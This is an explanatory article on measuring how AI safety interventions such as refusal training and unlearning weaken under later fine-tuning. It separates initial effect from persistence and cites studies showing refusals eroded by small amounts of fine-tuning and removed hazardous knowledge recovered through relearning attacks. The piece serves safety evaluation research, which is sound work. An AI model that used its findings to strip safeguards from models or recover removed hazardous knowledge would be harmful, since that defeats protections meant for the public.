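# Separating initial effect from persistence when measuring how AI safety interventions degrade

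## Safety interventions and the training that follows them

Large language models learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it, and some of what they learn is dangerous. Developers respond with safety interventions, which are any training or editing meant to make a model safer. Common ones are refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests; unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from it; and alignment fine-tuning, which shifts its general behavior toward what people want.

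After a safety intervention, the developer, a customer, or someone who has downloaded the model usually trains it further, which can weaken the intervention's effect. Researchers therefore test the model again after this training. If the result is bad, the intervention may have changed the model a great deal before later training reversed the change, or it may have changed the model little to begin with. The first case calls for a more durable method and the second for a stronger one.

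### Steps, epochs and checkpoints

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. To train the model, a program takes a small batch of examples, computes how improbable the model made the right text, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. Each adjustment is a step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. In an experiment in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), the training set had nearly 6,000 requests and each step used 64 of them, so an epoch was 94 steps and three and a half epochs were 329.

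Pretraining, the first and longest phase, gives a model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then continues training from the pretrained weights, usually on a much smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

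A checkpoint is a complete copy of the model, saved at a known point in training, that researchers can test or use as the starting point for new training. Developers seldom publish intermediate checkpoints, but with *K2-Horizon* (2026) the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released 380 checkpoints of six models, from every stage of their training. Testing at intervals during training shows how the model's behavior changes along the way. In the 329-step experiment, the researchers measured refusals before training and then eight times per epoch, or about once every twelve steps.

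### What each intervention changes, and how researchers score it

Refusal training is usually a form of supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that mixes ordinary requests and answers with harmful requests and polite refusals. The refusals can be a small share of the data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a share of about 5% was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), safety examples made up only 1.6% of the data in the first stage of dedicated safety training for Beam, a recent language model. These examples included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a refusal) and, to keep the model from refusing too much, harmless requests that look harmful. Refusal training changes the model's behaviour but may not remove the underlying knowledge.

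The usual score is the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. Researchers send the model a fixed list of such requests and have a second model judge the replies. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 requests in 11 categories, had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and calculated the share graded 5. Many papers call this kind of rate the attack success rate. Others count refusals instead, sometimes by searching the opening of each reply for phrases such as "I cannot".

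A graded alternative is the StrongREJECT score, which *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets out as a formula:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The judge marks refusal as 1 if the model declined and 0 if it did not. It also rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, and both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply scores the average of the two ratings, so one that is fully convincing but only half specific scores 0.75. A model that has stopped refusing but gives vague answers will look less safe on a simple count of refusals than on this score.

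Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, defines the goal as removing the influence of a "forget set" of training data while keeping the model useful for everything else. A separate "retain set" helps to preserve and check the model's other abilities. Most methods are forms of fine-tuning. One, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), alters the model's internal activations when it reads hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values when it reads harmless text. Unlearning's appeal over refusal training is that a jailbreak cannot draw out knowledge the model does not have. Further training is one way to test whether a method has removed the knowledge or only made it harder to reach.

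Li and colleagues also supplied the most common test of hazardous knowledge, a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security. It originally had 4,157 questions, while *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports 3,668. Lower accuracy indicates more forgetting until it reaches 25%, the score expected from guessing randomly among four choices (*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, 2025). Researchers usually report a general-knowledge exam alongside it, because an edit that ruins the whole model would also lower the hazardous-knowledge score.

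When the aim is to remove particular texts or facts, extraction strength is a finer measure. The tester gives the model a question and the first part of the stored answer, and finds the shortest opening after which the model reproduces the rest exactly. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the score is one minus that opening's share of the answer. A model that needs the first 15 of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) scores 0.25, and a model that needs none scores 1.

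Alignment fine-tuning is the broadest of the interventions and overlaps with refusal training. A pretrained model has learned to continue text, which does not in itself make it helpful, truthful or harmless. Developers therefore train it on human judgements, often pairs of answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. In direct preference optimisation, a widely used method, each step makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, and a frozen copy of the starting model is used as a reference to limit how far the model drifts. Because alignment fine-tuning has broad aims, studies measure it with a variety of scores. Many again use the harmful compliance rate. Some use the average rating from a reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses an agreement score on which 0.5 means that the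 model leans toward neither of two groups.

### Why training continues

One reason for further training after a safety intervention is customisation. When Qi and colleagues wrote their paper, Meta's guide to its Llama-2 models recommended fine-tuning them for particular products, and OpenAI had begun to let customers upload a dataset and receive a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on it. A school that wants a tutor or a firm that wants a support agent trains the model on data for that purpose, with no intention of undoing the safety training.

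Developers also keep training their own models. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* went through pretraining, four stages of mid-training, reinforcement learning of five separate specialists, a merger of the specialists into one model, and a last round of supervised fine-tuning aimed at gaps that testing had revealed. Stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, notes that DeepSeek-R1 alternated between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning twice. Later stages can weaken any intervention made before the end of such a sequence. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured the effects of two ordinary later stages, both unrelated to safety, on a model of about a billion weights that had learned to refuse during supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation for helpfulness lowered its refusal of harmful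 requests by 32 percentage points, averaged over three test sets, and reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers lowered it by 17.

Developers cannot see the last group of trainers, who fine-tune open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, stress that no one can recall it afterwards. They count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that developers can at most hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. If that is right, durability is a matter of degree, and a useful test has to record how much training an intervention withstood.

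Further training means any training after the intervention, whether ordinary, harmful or designed to restore removed knowledge. Unlearning researchers use the last kind as a relearning test to see how much of that knowledge returns.

### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem by fine-tuning two safety-trained chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful requests whose responses were graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The increases after training on Dolly were smaller. Additional epochs on Alpaca did not always raise the rate further, and Qi and colleagues suspected that overtrained models were becoming worse at answering all requests,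 including harmful ones.

Newer models have the same problem. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 examples from Alpaca, which took 25 steps, raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which comes from another developer, went from 7.3% to 63.6%. General knowledge suffered much less, with Llama's score on a broad exam falling from 69% to 55% and Qwen's from 74% to 70%. Both models are small by current standards, and the fine-tuning method mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged, 100 examples did not weaken Llama's refusals, but 5,000 raised its attack success rate to 44.8%.

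### Four scores

Most of these results compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Measuring how much of an intervention's effect remains also requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the intervention.

Suppose a model complies with 80 of every 100 harmful requests, and refusal training reduces this to 20. The developer keeps a copy without the refusal training, the untreated model, and gives both models the same further training, perhaps on customer-service conversations. Afterwards the untreated model complies with 84 requests and the treated one with 69. The initial effect is the difference between the two models before any further training, here 60 points. Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains as further training goes on, here a quarter (15 of the 60 points). The untreated model has to go through the further training too, because that training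 can raise or lower compliance by itself. Here it raised the untreated model's compliance by 4 points, which can't be due to a loss of refusal training because that model never had any.

Unlearning studies also need a reference model, one that was never trained on the material to be forgotten. The untreated model still has that knowledge, so researchers can use it to measure how far the unlearned model has moved, but not to see what complete removal would look like. Unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining a large model from scratch, so reference models mostly come from benchmarks in which researchers train a model on invented facts and then try to remove them. In one such benchmark, Chen and colleagues trained models directly on the forget set. Extraction strength rose from 0.064 to 0.081 in the reference model, which is ordinary learning of new material, and from 0.105 to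 0.420 in a model unlearned with a common method. The two models had started fairly close together, so something in the unlearned model evidently made the old facts easier to relearn.

Guo and colleagues supply a real set of scores for refusals. Before the harmless fine-tuning they gave some copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra refusal training, on either 256 examples or about 10,000. With the plain model as the untreated one, and the effect counted as its attack success rate minus that of the treated model, the figures are these:

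| Extra refusal training | Rate before | Rate after 100 harmless examples | Effect before | Effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated) | 6.2% | 75.4% | | |
| 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| About 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 6.2 points | 15.8 points |

The model in the last row went from no harmful replies to well over half, but its advantage over the untreated model grew. The copy with 256 examples had the same initial effect but ended up worse than the untreated model. The larger dataset did not give a lasting advantage with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the copy trained on 10,000 examples finished with a rate of harmful replies about 4 points above the untreated model's. The initial effect was small because Meta had already trained the plain model to refuse. That model was "untreated" only in that it hadn't been given the extra examples, and its rate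 of 6.2% left almost no room for improvement.

When a model scores badly after further training, the intervention may have faded, or it may have been weak from the start. Often only the treated model's late score is available, and it is compatible with either explanation. With all four scores, a reader can at least see where the difficulty lies.

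## Why one later score cannot separate a weak start from fast decay

Multiplying the initial effect by the retained share, the fraction of it that is left, gives the remaining effect. On a test where a lower score is safer, such as the harmful compliance rate, the treated model's score after further training is therefore

later score = untreated score − (initial effect × retained share)

or, with T and U for the treated and untreated scores after t steps, E for the initial effect and r for the retained share,

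T(t) = U(t) − E × r(t)

In the customer-service example above, 84 − (60 × 0.25) = 69.

Suppose a tester has only the later scores, 80% compliance for an untreated model and 50% for a treated one. The equation then fixes the product E × r at 30 points. An initial effect of 30 points that lasted completely fits, as does one of 40 points that kept three quarters of its size, one of 60 that kept half, and infinitely many other combinations. If the untreated model also had 80% compliance at the start, the initial effect cannot have been more than 80 points, so the retained share must be at least 37.5%, which still leaves a wide range. A tester who has only the treated model's score knows even less, because U is also unknown. If the two later scores are equal, the product is zero, which could mean that the intervention never worked or that its effect has completely disappeared.

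These would be less of a problem if strong interventions were always durable ones, but there is a theoretical reason to expect the two properties to come apart. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, analyse a simplified model in which unlearning pushes the weights away from their original values and further training pulls them back. Along any one direction,

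remaining displacement = starting displacement × (1 − learning rate × curvature)^steps

where curvature measures how sharply the loss in the further training rises as the weights move that way. If learning rate times curvature is 0.01, about 37% of the displacement is left after 100 steps. If it is 0.001, about 90% is left. How far a method moves the weights sets the starting displacement, while the directions it moves them in set the rate of return, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. The formula describes weights, though, and test scores need not follow them in proportion.

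### Two histories with the same score

In a hypothetical example, an untreated model complies with 80% of harmful requests throughout further training. Intervention A lowers this rate by 30 percentage points, and its effect never fades. Intervention B lowers it by 70 points at first, but its effect decays exponentially to 30 points at step 500. Its half-life is therefore about 409 steps, and its effect after t steps is 70 × 0.5^(t/409) points.

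| Steps of further training | Untreated model | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 80% | 50% | 21% |
| 500 | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 50% | 67% |

A study that tested only at step 500 would find a tie, one that tested only at step 100 would find B much safer, and one that tested only at step 1,000 would find B clearly worse.

Chen and colleagues report a similar real case. They applied several unlearning methods to Zephyr-7B, a chat model with about 7 billion weights, and tested it on the computer-security part of Li and colleagues' hazardous-knowledge questions. The methods included RMU, Li and colleagues' method of altering activations; selective pruning, which deletes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set; and Chen and colleagues' own forget-retain pruning, which deletes single weights rather than whole neurons. They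 then trained each model for one epoch on the retain set alone. The effects and retained shares below are calculated from their accuracies.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Initial effect | Remaining effect | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated) | 44.6% | 43.0% | | | |
| RMU | 27.0% | 42.4% | 17.6 points | 0.6 points | 3% |
| Selective pruning | 41.4% | 40.7% | 3.2 points | 2.3 points | 72% |
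| Forget-retain pruning | 34.4% | 37.6% | 10.2 points | 5.4 points | 53% |

After the further training, RMU and selective pruning are less than two points apart, and both are only a little below the untreated model. RMU had initially brought the model almost down to the 25% expected from guessing, then lost nearly all of that effect, while selective pruning had a small initial effect and kept most of it. The later scores alone could suggest that the two methods share a weakness. Forget-retain pruning was in the middle on both initial effect and retained share, yet it had the largest remaining effect, because the remaining effect is the product of the two. It also reduced general ability the most, by about five points on a broad exam. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed, and selective pruning's effect was only two or three points, so its 72% retained share is a rough figure. The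 contrast with RMU's 3% is too large for that uncertainty to matter much.

### Mistaken verdicts

One mistake is to call an intervention fragile when it was weak from the start. With intervention A, a tester who sees 50% compliance after fine-tuning may well blame the fine-tuning, although it did no damage. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) warn against this kind of reading in *TamperBench*, a framework for testing how well safeguards survive tampering. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and recorded each model's worst StrongREJECT score. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, among the highest, but it had started at 0.64, so it rose by only 0.26. Its base version, which has had no instruction training, started at 0.31 and must have risen by at least 0.55, since every undefended model of this size ended between 0.86 and 0.90. Hossain and colleagues attribute the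 instruction-tuned model's high final score partly to weak safety at the start. They think the base model started low mostly because it was bad at following instructions, not because it was safe.

The opposite mistake is to call an ineffective intervention durable because nothing came back. This tends to happen when a study reports only the change in score during further training. If the untreated model's score stays constant, that change is

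score regained = initial effect × (1 − retained share)

which is again one number for two unknowns. It is close to zero if the effect lasted, and also if there was hardly any effect to lose. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a larger model, its hazardous knowledge was nearly intact beforehand and none returned afterwards, so by this measure the noise was at least as robust as their own method. Real methods can be nearly as inert: Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, put three of the twelve they applied to one model in a "no-op" class, meaning that the model's internal sensitivity to the hazardous text had barely changed.

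The ranking of interventions can also reverse depending on the checkpoint chosen. Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments compared three methods on a small model that had learned invented biographies. Before further training, RMU had the best extraction strength (lower is better) at 0.035, against 0.062 for forget-retain pruning and 0.085 for a third method. After one epoch on a mixture of the forget and retain sets, RMU was the worst at 0.461, against 0.120 and 0.137. With half the learning rate, RMU was still the best after one epoch, at 0.047. A researcher who used the lower learning rate or stopped early would therefore have recommended RMU, even though it ranked last under slightly harsher training.

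Some defences make attribution harder because they act on both the initial effect and its persistence. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) discusses one called Antibody, which replaces the original safety training and also modifies the later fine-tuning. The new safety training has a different objective and lasts 20 epochs instead of the standard 3. A good final score could come from the objective, the extra epochs or the protection during fine-tuning, so the paper reports Antibody separately and also applies its own fine-tuning defence to the Antibody-trained model.

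### What a second score adds

Testing the treated model both before and after further training removes much of the ambiguity. In the constructed example, the untreated model stays at 80%, so starting scores of 50% for A and 10% for B are enough to tell the two apart.

Researchers can also use the starting score to choose a fair comparison. If two treated models start level and the untreated model is the same, any later difference between them must come from the retained share. Xiao and colleagues made this comparison to test their addition to an existing unlearning method. In their main experiment on computer-security knowledge, a relearning test raised accuracy from 20.2% to 37.2% with the existing method and from 25.9% to 31.6% with the addition. The models regained 17.0 and 5.7 points, but Xiao and colleagues note that such gaps are hard to interpret when the starting accuracies differ.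 They therefore saved a checkpoint at every epoch of unlearning, ran the relearning test on each, and compared two that began almost level. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 38.9% with the existing method and from 23.9% to 32.6% with the addition. The difference in points regained shrank from 11.3 to 6.6, so the unequal start explained only part of the original difference.

But a starting score can't replace the later one. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers trained two models to imitate a reference model that lacked an unwanted capability. The first started from a model that already had the capability, the second from random weights. Both came to behave much like the reference model, but over 500 steps of relearning, the first regained the capability quickly while the second was much more resistant. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, find a less extreme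 version of this among ordinary unlearning methods. Four methods lowered one model's average accuracy on hazardous questions from 62.1% to between 38.9% and 42.9%. The one they propose, which edits only the components that seem to carry the knowledge, consistently lost its effect more slowly.

Two scores still do not determine the shape of the curve. Intervention B goes from 10% compliance at the start to 50% at step 500. An intervention that lost a steady 8 points of its effect per 100 steps would give the same two scores, and so would one that lost 40 points in the first 50 steps and nothing afterwards. By step 1,000, compliance would be 67% for B, 80% for the intervention with steady loss, whose effect would have run out at step 875, and 50% for the one with early loss. A developer who expects customers to train for 1,000 steps would need to know which curve the intervention follows.

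Researchers who study child development have argued about this problem for decades, because each additional measurement can take them a year. Hawes, Littlefield and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal analysis of the ABCD® study*, a guide to analysing a ten-year study of American adolescents, repeat an old warning: "Two waves of data are better than one, but maybe not much better". They explain that two measurements can only estimate change as a straight line. Parsons and McCormick (2024), in *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, simulated 1,000 samples of 200 people, gave each person a known rate of change, and added enough noise to make up half the variation in the scores. Two measurements per person estimated the group's average rate without bias, but the estimated rates for individuals correlated with the true ones at only 0.41. A third measurement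 raised this to 0.57. If the same holds for language models, a before-and-after study of many training runs can give a fair estimate of how much of its effect a method loses on average, but only a poor estimate of how fast any one model is changing.

*Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* replies that two measurements can capture individual change very well if the test is reliable and enough time passes between them. This is encouraging for AI research, where testers can easily add prompts to reduce noise. But the paper assumes linear change, while Xiao and colleagues' formula implies exponential decay at different rates in different directions. If that is roughly right, an intervention's effect might drop quickly at first and then level off, and a straight line through two points would miss this pattern no matter how precise the scores were.

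Two scores of the treated model also don't show how much the untreated model drifted. In the Zephyr experiment, the untreated model's accuracy fell by 1.6 points during the further training. Comparing both methods' later scores with the original 44.6% would make selective pruning's effect appear to grow from 3.2 points to 3.9, when it actually shrank to 2.3. It would also put RMU's retained share at about 12% rather than 3%.

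Education research has the same difficulty with "fade-out", the shrinking of a programme's benefit after it ends. *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements* reports that participants' advantage over a comparison group fell from 0.33 standard deviations to 0.22. Both groups had improved since the programme ended, but the comparison group had improved more, perhaps because schools gave those children extra help. Education researchers often report the initial size of an effect separately from its persistence rate, the share that remains later. A meta-analysis cited in *Timing Matters*, a review of research on reading, puts the persistence rate at 45% after six to twelve months and 18% after one to two years.

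### When one later score is enough

Some decisions don't require separating the initial effect from its persistence. If the question is how dangerous a model will be after a fixed amount of further training, the score at that point is the answer. A customer who will fine-tune for exactly 500 steps and then deploy the model has no reason to prefer A to B. The customer doesn't need the untreated model for comparison either, because they care about the harmful replies and not about what prevented them.

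OpenAI faced a question of this kind before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. It performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas, and this contributed to the decision to release. The comparison did not depend on how much the original safeguards had achieved or how quickly they gave way. The worst-case score in *TamperBench* serves a similar purpose. Hossain and colleagues searched over 40 training configurations for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, which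 is reason enough not to rely on refusals in a model that anyone can retrain.

The argument holds only when the amount of further training is fixed. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can cap the number of steps, but nobody can do so for open weights. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, complain that researchers usually test defences against harmful fine-tuning at one set budget, even though an attacker can keep training. They recommend testing repeatedly as training continues and comparing the results with those of an undefended model trained the same way. Even then, the tests don't show what would happen after the last checkpoint. In their own runs of 3,375 steps, one defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and they say they can't tell whether it would have survived a longer attack. A single late score also doesn't show how the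 model behaved earlier. If people are using the model while training continues, B prevents many harmful replies before step 500 that A would have allowed.

A developer also cannot tell from the late score whether to improve an intervention's initial effect or its durability. A already keeps its whole effect, so making it more durable would gain nothing, but doubling its initial effect to 60 points would cut compliance at step 500 from 50% to 20%. B would benefit more from greater durability. Raising its initial effect to the maximum of 80 points would lower compliance at step 500 only to 46%, while doubling its half-life would lower it to 34%.

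## Measuring the effect at the start

The share of an effect that remains is meaningless if the intervention had no initial effect. Before concluding that an intervention fades or lasts, researchers need to know that it changed the behaviour it targeted and that the model still works.

Ataee and Triantafillou show how misleading a relearning test can be if it ignores the effect at the start. They applied 12 unlearning methods to four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, then gave the models produced by 11 of those methods the same small amount of further training, five epochs on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows the results for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Hazardous accuracy is the average of its scores on the biology and computer-security questions. DPO, NPO and SimNPO adapt preference optimisation to unlearning by treating the hazardous text as a bad answer, and Adaptive-RMU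 is a variant of RMU.

| Method | Hazardous accuracy after unlearning | After the relearning test | Points regained | General accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untreated) | 57.0% | | | 65.7% |
| Three ineffective methods | 56.7–57.3% | 57.1–57.3% | −0.2 to 0.6 | 65.7–65.9% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 57.6% | 5.9 | 64.1% |
| NPO | 40.3% | 56.2% | 15.9 | 62.9% |
| SimNPO | 38.8% | 56.1% | 17.3 | 60.8% |
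| RMU | 29.4% | 56.8% | 27.4 | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.3% | 56.5% | 30.2 | 61.4% |
| Three destructive methods | 23.5–25.7% | 24.6–25.8% | 0.0 to 1.2 | 24.0–26.8% |

The number of points regained doesn't show whether removed knowledge stays removed for the ineffective and destructive methods. Both groups look much more durable than the other five methods on this measure, but the ineffective ones had removed nothing that could return, and the destructive ones had left a model that scored about as well as random guessing on every subject.

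The column of points regained is misleading even for the five methods that worked. All five models ended between 56.1% and 57.6%, about where the models whose treatment hadn't worked ended. Those models can stand in for an untreated one, since they were almost identical to it at the start. By that comparison, all five methods lost almost all of their effect. The DPO model regained the fewest points only because DPO had removed the fewest.

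### Telling the groups apart

Ataee and Triantafillou sort the methods by looking inside the model. For a given text, they calculate how strongly the model's loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, square the result, and average it over a few hundred texts. This gives a list with one sensitivity per weight. They make the list before and after unlearning and compare the two:

shift = size of the difference between the lists / size of the original list × 100%

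The shift is measured on hazardous text, harmless text from the same fields, and general text from Wikipedia. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, the unlearning is classed as a no-op. It is classed as globally destructive if the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three quarters of the larger of the other two. Otherwise, the method is classed as mainly affecting the field it targeted. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU produced shifts of 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on related harmless text and 0.2% on general text. Gradient ascent, a destructive method that runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, produced shifts of 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, respectively. The three-quarters threshold comes from the data, because the ratio of the general-text shift to the larger of the other two was never between 0.66 and 0.85 across 65 runs that had changed the model.

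The measure has limits, most of which Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge. A shift shows that the model responds differently to a text, but not whether it has lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. The classes also sometimes conflict with the test scores. On the largest model, Qwen3-32B, Adaptive-RMU counted as a no-op, although hazardous accuracy had fallen from 70.8% to 65.5% and the relearning test brought back 6.0 points. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent counted as destructive and had cut general accuracy to 26%, yet the model regained 16.5 points. Removing a few invented facts that a model has only recently learned may require only a small internal change, so a no-op on that task can be a success or a failure.

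Ataee and Triantafillou also report that, across the 11 methods, a larger shift on hazardous text went with more points regained (a rank correlation of 0.65). This is weaker evidence about durability than it seems, because the methods that worked lost nearly all of their effect, so the points regained are almost the same as the initial effect. The correlation may only show that methods with a larger initial effect also changed the model's internals more.

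Two ordinary test scores can mostly replace the internal measure when deciding whether a claim about decay makes sense. A method is ineffective if the treated model's hazardous-knowledge score is no lower than the untreated model's, and destructive if the treated model's score on a general exam collapses. The internal measure took two to three hours per checkpoint on the smaller models, while the unlearning took 10 to 15 minutes.

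However, a general exam can miss damage close to the target. On 100 questions about ordinary computer security, Llama-3.1-8B got 82 right after one of the ineffective methods, 58 after RMU and 32 after Adaptive-RMU. Its general accuracy had barely changed after RMU. RMU and Adaptive-RMU had evidently suppressed much of the subject along with the hazardous part. To tell whether an intervention worked as intended, a tester needs questions from the same field that the model should still be able to answer. For refusal training, the equivalent is a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

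### Models that break or recover later

Checking once that the model works is not enough, because further training can change that too. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned the text of some books and still scored 32.8 on a test of the books it was supposed to remember. After 50 steps of relearning, that score fell to 8.7. The researchers had expected it to rise, and they suspect that unlearning had left the weights unstable. After such a drop, a low score on the forgotten books could easily be mistaken for evidence that the unlearning had persisted.

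A destructive method can look durable or fragile depending on whether further training makes the model usable again. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent reduced a small model's utility, a combined score for everything it should have retained, to zero. One epoch of training on a mixture of the forget and retain sets then raised utility to 0.601 and extraction strength from 0.033 to 0.486. Ataee and Triantafillou's model, also broken by gradient ascent, stayed broken after further training on 50 hazardous documents, perhaps because that was too little data to repair it.

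Much milder damage may also matter. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same further training. The researchers split each run at the point where the model's loss on retained text first rose by more than 0.1%. Forgetting achieved before that point lasted, but further training usually reversed forgetting achieved after it. A drop too small to show up on an exam may therefore be a sign of poor durability, though not for every method, since Chen and colleagues' forget-retain pruning does far more damage than that and still keeps most of its effect.

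### The reference model as a yardstick

A low score can still be higher than complete removal would produce, or it can be lower. The reference model, which never learned the material, gives a starting score to compare against. Giving it the same further training also shows how fast a model learns the material for the first time.

The speed of relearning matters because a model can match the reference model's answers and still retain a capability the reference model lacks, as the imitation experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* showed. In one version, the unwanted capability was Korean, and the reference model had trained only on English. The bilingual model trained to imitate it appeared in behavioural tests to have forgotten Korean completely, yet it relearned Korean much faster than the reference model learned it. The imitator that started from random weights took about as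 long to learn Korean as the reference model did.

An unlearned model that learned more slowly than the reference model would also be odd, but for a different reason. *UNO* (2025) reports both faster and slower relearning in image generators that had unlearned one kind of picture. With photographs of celebrities, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained reference model did over the same 50 updates. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced the forgotten digit less often than the reference model did. Removal alone can't explain the digit result, because the reference model had never seen that digit, so something in the unlearned models must have been hindering relearning. Training both kinds of model on an unrelated new subject could test whether the hindrance is specific to the forgotten material or slows other learning too.

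A starting score below the reference model's is also a warning sign. A model that never read a text can still guess parts of it, so a model that scores lower has learned to avoid the right answer or has lost some general ability. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) treats this as over-forgetting and counts it against a method. In its test on news articles, the four methods that pushed word-for-word recall below the reference model's level also substantially damaged knowledge the model was meant to keep. Chen and colleagues' gradient ascent model fits this pattern, with an extraction strength of 0.033 and a utility of zero.

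Training one reference model may not be enough, since two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore defines correct forgetting by the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce. With several reference models, a researcher can see whether a treated model's score falls outside the range that retraining would give by chance. When no reference model exists, as is usual for hazardous knowledge from pretraining, researchers tend to use the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. That baseline is probably too low, because a model with good general knowledge of biology could work out some of the answers.

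### Matching on starting level and on utility

Comparing treated models that start level isolates persistence, and Chen and colleagues use this to rule out the possibility that their pruning method does well merely because it forgets more to begin with. These are their results for removing a tenth of a set of invented biographies, after which every model trained for one epoch on the forget and retain sets together:

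| Method | Extraction strength at the start | Utility at the start | Extraction strength regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.060 | 0.593 | 0.008 |
| RMU | 0.056 | 0.577 | 0.644 |
| Gradient difference | 0.082 | 0.442 | 0.430 |
| NPO | 0.096 | 0.402 | 0.300 |
| Selective pruning | 0.131 | 0.499 | 0.144 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.062 | 0.408 | 0.059 |

RMU and forget-retain pruning started 0.006 apart, both very close to the reference model, but RMU then regained about eleven times as much, so their persistence differs. The starting scores in the table span only 0.075, far too little to account for the later gaps of several tenths. In the other rows, the amount regained falls as the starting score rises, which could suggest that methods that forget more have more to regain, but forget-retain pruning doesn't follow this pattern.

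Pruning left the model with a utility of 0.408, compared with 0.593 for the reference model and 0.577 for RMU, and a damaged model may be slow to relearn anything. To test this, Chen and colleagues varied how strongly each method acted and compared checkpoints with about the same utility. At a utility of around 0.52, the RMU model regained 0.304 and the pruned model 0.156. At around 0.45, they regained 0.228 and 0.075. Across all the comparisons, which included smaller forget sets, RMU models regained between 1.9 and 4.9 times as much as pruned models.

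The advantage survives, but it is a good deal smaller than elevenfold. The first check matches checkpoints only on starting score and the second only on utility, and no pair is matched on both. All the results also come from one random seed. Still, the pruned model's utility rose from 0.408 to 0.488 during the same epoch in which it regained so little of the forgotten material, which counts against the idea that it could not learn. Xiao and colleagues, who matched starting accuracy in their comparison, likewise report that their addition leaves general exam scores about the same or better.

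Chen and colleagues also compared the two pruning methods at equal numbers of deleted weights and at nearly equal total change to the weights. In both comparisons, models pruned with the forget-retain method regained less than half as much as those pruned selectively. This makes it more likely that the choice of weights explains the difference, although the starting scores also differed.

### Checkpoints chosen for a low score

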